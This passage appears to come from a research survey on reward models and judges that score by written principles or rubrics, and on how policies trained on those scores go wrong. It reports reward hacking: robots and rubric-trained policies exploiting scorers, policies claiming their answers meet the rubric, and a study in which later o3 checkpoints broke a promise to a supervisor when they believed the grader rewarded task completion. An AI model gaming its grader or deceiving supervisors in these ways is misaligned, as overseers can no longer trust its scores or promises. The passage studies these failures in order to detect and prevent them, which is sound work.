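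The effect also appears in models that read text and pictures together. LLaVA, an open model built on CLIP's image encoder, tended to answer "Yes" to questions about things that often occur together, whether or not that was correct. If a developer used the probability of "Yes" as a reward, as VQAScore does, such a model could reward familiar combinations too highly. Qu and Xie tested a 7-billion-parameter version from 2023, so stronger models may do this less.

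### Whether more varied principles help

Rare words are a smaller problem for judges and principle-following models, because a large language model's training data contains nearly all the words a developer would use. It is still unclear whether training on many different principles teaches a model to score by a new one.

Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on 1,414 principles, then gave it the same principle for every test question and compared it with a model trained on only one principle. The model with varied training was 2.0 points more accurate on RM-Bench and 0.5 points less accurate on JudgeBench. Varied training therefore did no real harm for a developer who needs only one principle, and may have helped. But the experiment didn't test a new principle, so it doesn't show how far the training generalises.

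*RewardAnything* tests new principles and reports that ordinary reward models often struggle with principles outside their training. But those models never learned to read principles, so their difficulty is weak evidence of how novelty affects control. The 50 test principles also belong to the same five categories as the 150 training principles, and many are probably new wordings or combinations of familiar ideas about things like structure and tone.

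Gunjal and colleagues used the same judge to train policies with either complete rubrics or only the essential criteria. The policies trained with complete rubrics scored higher on HealthBench, at 37.2% against 34.9%. Only the text given to the judge changed, so rubric experiments like this one don't show how the words a judge saw in its own training affect control.

The most direct evidence that variety helps comes from work that changed the scorer's training data. ReWiND's extra instructions and Pitis and colleagues' reversing pairs both helped with text unlike that in training, but neither experiment varied the number of principles while holding everything else fixed. A cleaner experiment would train the same model on 10, 100 and 1,000 principles with the same total number of comparisons, leave a whole category such as tone out of training, and run reversal tests on that category. If the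 flip rate rose with the number of principles, the model would be learning something general about how to follow text.

### Knowing a word and scoring by it

There is a good argument that vocabulary matters little after pretraining. LOReL worked fairly well with words missing from its reward data, even though it used DistilBERT, which is tiny by current standards. Sun and colleagues' principle against self-comment and Ashkinaze and colleagues' test with values stated in words also support this argument.

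All of this shows that models can connect new words with familiar qualities. It is weaker evidence about scoring, where the word must also outweigh everything else that affects the reward. A developer can test the two separately by asking the model which of two answers is terser, then having it score both under "prefer the terser answer". If the model identifies the terser answer but scores the other one higher, it understands the word well enough, and a clearer synonym is unlikely to help.

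*Omni-Reward* (2025) provides a rough measure of the second problem. The researchers first recorded which response each model preferred without a criterion. They then supplied the criterion and split the pairs by whether that initial preference matched the correct answer. When it didn't match, accuracy was 26.3% lower for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it did.

A model that ignored the criterion would be right every time in the first group and wrong every time in the second, so these models were clearly using the text. Their own preferences still seem to have caused some wrong verdicts. The drop in accuracy probably overstates this effect, because a pair that a model misjudges for another reason, such as a missed detail in a picture, is also more likely to fall in the second group. Both models date from 2024.

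A reward model that writes out its criteria may not score by them either. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* points out that a model can write sensible criteria and then give a verdict on each that merely copies its overall preference. If it already prefers response A, it may declare A the winner on clarity, accuracy and brevity. As with flawed critiques, ordinary training still rewards such an evaluation if the overall verdict is right.

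The proposed remedy is a second model, the probe, which learns from a stronger model's evaluations to predict the winner under one criterion at a time. The researchers freeze the probe and reward the main model for agreeing with it. If the main model writes five criteria and its verdicts match the probe's on four, it earns 0.8 for this part of the reward. But the main model keeps writing new criteria as it trains, and many of them aren't in the probe's training data. The reward for following the written criteria therefore depends on how well the probe handles criteria it wasn't trained on.

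## Training a policy on a reward set by text

Even when a scorer correctly links the text to the quality it describes, a policy trained on the scores may improve mainly in other qualities. Optimization raises everything the scorer rewards, including qualities the text doesn't mention. In an extreme case, the story-writing policy trained on CARP's scores exploited them until its writing collapsed.

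### How selection raises the wrong quality

Suppose the reward for a response is

R = w·Q + √(1 − w²)·U,

where Q is the quality that the text names and U is an unrelated quality that the scorer also rewards. Across the policy's responses, Q and U are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward then has a standard deviation of 1 too, and w is its correlation with Q.

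If the policy writes 64 responses and the software keeps the one with the highest reward, that reward is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. For a response with reward R, the expected value of the intended quality Q is w·R, and that of the unrelated quality U is √(1 − w²)·R. With w = 0.3, keeping the best of 64 responses therefore raises Q by about 0.7 standard deviations on average and U by about 2.2.

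The weight w also determines how often the scorer ranks a pair of responses correctly by Q. The share is ½ + arcsin(w)/π.

| w | Pairs ranked correctly | Gain in the intended quality | Gain in the unrelated quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 70% | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.71 | 75% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 2.1 | 1.0 |

In this model, the scorer must rank 75% of pairs correctly for selection to raise the intended quality as much as the unrelated one.

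Suppose the developer reverses the text and w changes from 0.3 to −0.3. The scores change in the right direction, and so does Q, which now falls by 0.7 instead of rising. But U rises by 2.2 with either text, so the most noticeable change in the selected responses is the same.

This does little harm if U is something like an extra heading. But if each unit of U lowers overall quality by half a unit, overall quality changes by 0.7 − 0.5 × 2.2 = −0.4, while the reward rises by 2.3.

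Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can raise both Q and U further. Its exact solution raises Q by w/β and U by √(1 − w²)/β, which is 1.5 and 4.8 for w = 0.3 and β = 0.2. The ratio is the same as before, though real rewards are unlikely to stay normally distributed so far from the starting policy. The model also assumes that all of the scorer's error favours one quality. If the error were split equally among nine unrelated qualities, each would rise by only about 0.7 in the best-of-64 example, so one consistent bias is more visible in the policy than many small ones.

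### Visual rewards that accept failures

*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports an example of such an error. On a simulated door-opening task, a policy trained with a similarity reward moved the robot arm's gripper to where it would be after opening the door, but never touched the handle. Across ten tasks, policies trained on cosine similarity alone had a success rate of 0%, although a humanoid had learned to kneel with the same kind of reward.

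A plain task reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise gave an average success rate of 37%. Adding LIV's similarity score lowered the rate to 28%, and adding CLIP's gave 38%. With only five runs per task, the drop with LIV could be partly chance, but neither score clearly helped.

Fu and colleagues' remedy has two parts. They train two small networks on top of the frozen scorer, so that pictures from successful attempts score higher than pictures from failed ones. Until there are enough successes to learn from, a second policy, trained only on the task reward, takes turns with the main one controlling the arm and moves it out of positions where the similarity reward has trapped it. Taking turns raised success to 54%, and both parts together raised it to 76%. The method needs a true task reward to identify the successes, so a developer who has only a phrase can't use it.

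Rewarding a failure (a false positive) seems to do more harm than not rewarding a success. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with artificial errors in the rewards given to game-playing policies. Removing some of the correct rewards hurt less than keeping them all and adding small rewards of 0.1 in the wrong places. A missing reward slows learning, while a false one can give the policy something easier to do than the task. When the rewards came from real similarity scores, policies playing *Montezuma's Revenge* collected rewards for falling off cliffs.

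Huang and colleagues then made the reward stricter. The policy receives it only once per instruction, only above a high similarity threshold, and with a deduction for instructions that the scorer often judges fulfilled. With one scorer, this raised the score on a navigation task from 12.4 to 37.5. But a policy trained with only a bonus for exploring new situations, which uses no text, scored 55.5. In a survival game, adding the stricter reward to the exploration bonus still lowered the score, from 19.7 to at most 13.1.

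False negatives can do little harm. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes a checker that rejected every answer written in English, even correct ones. Training was slow at first, but a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. A checker that rejects every answer in a subject does more harm, because the policy has nothing to learn from.

General vision-language models still make these errors. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that when models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the rewards for robots, most failures were reward hacking, with high predicted progress and little true success. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the predicted reward rose throughout training on a task that the policy never completed. Lee and colleagues found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 mistakenly gave 5 out of 5 to a robot still holding the toy monkey above its target. A stricter threshold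 can also help. *VLAW* (2026) counted an attempt as successful only if its model's probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives in 40 hand-labelled attempts.

### Success and the wrong behaviour rising together

A false positive is harder to notice if true success also rises. *CriticHack* reports this for the scorer that could not tell which drawer an instruction meant. The researchers trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer:

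| Reward | Opened the middle drawer | Opened a different drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17% | 14% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% |
| The simulator's true completion signal | 31% | 16% |
| Robometer, with the other drawers put back | 31% | 16% |

On a real robot, the Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 10% for the policies trained on true completion. A developer who looked only at the success rate would miss this difference and conclude that Robometer worked.

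The formula for training with a KL penalty explains this. When training changes the policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average reward is higher than the average over all attempts. Before training, the average reward was 0.64 for opening the middle drawer, 0.61 for opening a different one, and 0.32 over all attempts. Most attempts achieved nothing and scored low, so training replaced them with both successes and wrong-drawer failures, even though the wrong drawer scored slightly lower than the right one.

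A developer can therefore check for the problem before training by scoring a few hundred attempts from the starting policy and comparing the averages. When a wrong outcome replaces only one other outcome, the developer should compare those two. The check correctly predicted the result in all nine of the researchers' training studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions in advance.

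The last row of the table shows results with their fix. After each attempt, the software returns every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, renders the pictures again, and scores the new pictures, so opening the wrong drawer earns little reward. This requires a simulator, but no labels and no change to the instruction.

### Rubric scores that rise without better answers

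Training on written criteria often improves a policy. People familiar with OpenAI's safety rules confirmed the gains from its rule-based rewards, and the assistant in *RewardAnything*'s case study changed as its principle described. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on medical tasks and rubrics that other models had written. Its score also rose on tests in other fields that used experts' rubrics, from 18.9% to 25.5% in finance and law and from 34.5% to 42.5% on reports in science and business.

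Other policies mostly learn to satisfy the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions and compared the training judge's verdicts with those of three stronger models from different companies. Every 25 steps, they counted the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met but all three outside judges rejected.

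This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. The most common error, in about a third of cases, was to mark a criterion as met when the response met only some of its requirements. A writer can reduce this risk by putting each requirement in its own criterion.

A better judge didn't solve the second problem, which was in the rubric. The outside judges compared the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b against the untrained model on medical questions. With the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what the policy gained and lost:

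| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that reward including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Little of it penalised errors or padding, which are harder to list in advance. These weights are only correlated with the decline, but the correlation fits the selection model, with coverage as the rewarded quality and length rising with it.

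### The same criteria, combined differently

The way the software adds up the criteria can matter as much as their wording. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes medical policies trained on the same rubrics but with different ways of turning the verdicts into a reward. A language model then graded the policies on "rubric coverage", using detailed rubrics like those in training, and on "appropriateness", using criteria written by physicians and not used in training.

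| How the reward combined the criteria | Rubric coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Each criterion scored separately, then a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group is met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

When the reward is a weighted sum of criteria, a policy can make up for missing the one decision that matters by meeting several easy criteria. The policy trained on this sum answered the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters. It failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was about not burying the referral in a long text.

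The researchers could detect this incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and rescored them. Naming a medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

The last two methods in the table recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without changing the wording of the criteria. The best results still fell far short of the untrained model, though the untrained model's cautious answers covered less of the rubrics. The harm also depended on the subject. In writing, the same weighted sum produced a policy that judges without a rubric preferred to the untrained model in nearly every comparison. The researchers don't know why writing differs.

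Policies can also satisfy a judge by claiming that their responses are correct or meet the rubric, as *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes. Scores fell when a judge regraded such responses under an instruction not to reward claims alone. In one run, all eight responses to a prompt received full marks in 41% of cases, so their scores did not distinguish them.

### Adding a sentence for each exploit

The usual response to an exploit is to add a sentence that forbids it, like SALMON's principles against self-praise. Dai and colleagues automated this process. Before the policy trains on a task, a language model reads the task's rubric and writes a deliberately useless answer that meets as many criteria as possible. The same model writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer doesn't score at least 0.20 higher than the useless one, a repair step adds criteria that favour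 the honest answer and rewrites the task and its rubric. The attack then starts again.

One rubric was for a question about preventing strokes in an 82-year-old. The answer that exploited it gave the patient one point for age on a standard risk scale instead of two, and recommended a reduced dose of a blood thinner without justification. No criterion covered either mistake. After the researchers' system added criteria for both, the policy's average reward on this task fell from 0.94 to 0.48, because the original rubric had given its answers undeserved credit.

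Across the tasks, repair reduced the useless answer's average lead from 0.43 to 0.01, but after the first repair during training, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84%). Adding the adversary still raised the policy's score on a test with physicians' rubrics from 50.6% to 53.3%. Repeatedly revising only the general instructions for writing tasks and rubrics had already raised it from 42.4% to 50.6%, so three quarters of the total gain came without patching individual exploits.

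One reason for the new exploits is that it is easier for a rubric to list what an answer should include than everything that might be wrong with it. Dai and colleagues sorted 12,147 exploits from training. In a third of them, the answer contained wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalised. Another 29% relied on loose wording in the rubric, such as "mentions in some way", and 14% on a rubric that was wrong or out of date. A missing requirement accounted for 1% at most, yet about four fifths of the criteria the repair step added were requirements. Some requirements can also catch errors, such as one to state the correct risk score. But general penalties for false content might prevent more exploits per sentence.

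Each patch needs extra model calls for the attack and repair, and a longer list of criteria makes a judge's verdicts less stable if the judge checks them all in one prompt. The repair step also keeps a criterion that separates just two answers, so the criterion may reflect an accidental difference between them. A clause against one bad habit can work as intended but have little effect on the policy overall. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, recommending a needless test raised the reward slightly before the rubric had clauses that void a group of criteria after a serious fault, and lowered it by 5.8 points once they were added. But removing the clauses lowered the trained policy's appropriateness by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

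### Learning what the grader wants

A policy could also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, whatever its users or developers want. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, such a policy looks the same as one that shares the intention. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

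In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For the other, they stated the reverse. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by using a certain tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use it. The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late stage of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training.

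| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader would reward. The researchers found the same trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. When the documents set users against leadership and didn't mention the grader, the gap changed little over the run. The method also produced a plausible result for a model that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests. That model's average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

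This suggests that a policy trained on a reward written in words may learn to follow the text only where it predicts that it will be graded by that text. The finished policy's test results could then look excellent because the tests resemble grading. The text could even seem to have a strong influence on the policy, since a policy that adapts to its grader would readily change its behaviour when the grading standard changed.

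The experiment covers one training run of one model, and its invented graders checked code instead of applying a constitution, so it doesn't show that written rewards cause this. The documents may also have changed the models in other ways. The experiment also doesn't show that a vague principle is worse than an exact test, since a policy can learn to predict what either one rewards. A direct study would train policies with a judge that reads a constitution, then change their beliefs about what that judge rewards.

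### What to monitor in a run

A developer can't use the training score to decide when to stop training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, the score was still at or near its peak at the end, long after the outside judges' scores had stopped rising. The damage can also come early. In a rerun of the medical experiment with the weighted sum, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

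A second judge gives a better signal. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes grading the policy's answers to a separate set of prompts every 20 steps, with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. The developer tracks the gap between their scores and the share of criteria that only the training judge accepts. The second judge should come from another family because a judge related to the training judge understated the loss in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. It should also compare some answers without the rubric, since only that comparison revealed the problem in Mahmoud and colleagues' run with the strong judge.

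Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write those answers without the rubric. This difference shrank while the policy was really improving. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of when the outside judges' scores peaked.

Rescoring the same answers under a paraphrase of the text tests whether the policy has fitted the particular wording. If the average score rises from 0.50 to 0.80 during training, but only from 0.50 to 0.60 under the paraphrase, two thirds of the gain depends on the wording. Rescoring the answers under a text with the opposite meaning is another test, because their scores should then fall over training. If the scores rise, the policy has probably improved at something the scorer rewards under any text.

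People should also check some of the answers, especially those with the highest rewards and those on which the judges disagree, because exploits are most likely there. A random sample is still necessary to estimate how common a fault is. If none of 50 randomly chosen answers has the fault, the true rate could be as high as 6%.

The developer also has to decide which unrelated qualities to measure. For small changes to the policy, a quality rises in proportion to its covariance with the reward, so the developer can forecast which qualities will rise by scoring a few hundred of the starting policy's answers and seeing which measurable features go with a high reward. For written answers, the results above suggest starting with length, the number of factual claims, the share of those that are false, and statements in which the answer praises itself. For robots, they suggest counting how often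 the policy performs the right action on the wrong object. Plotting the parts of a rubric separately can also help, since *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that some parts fell steadily while the total rose, and that policies favoured the qualities covered by the most criteria.
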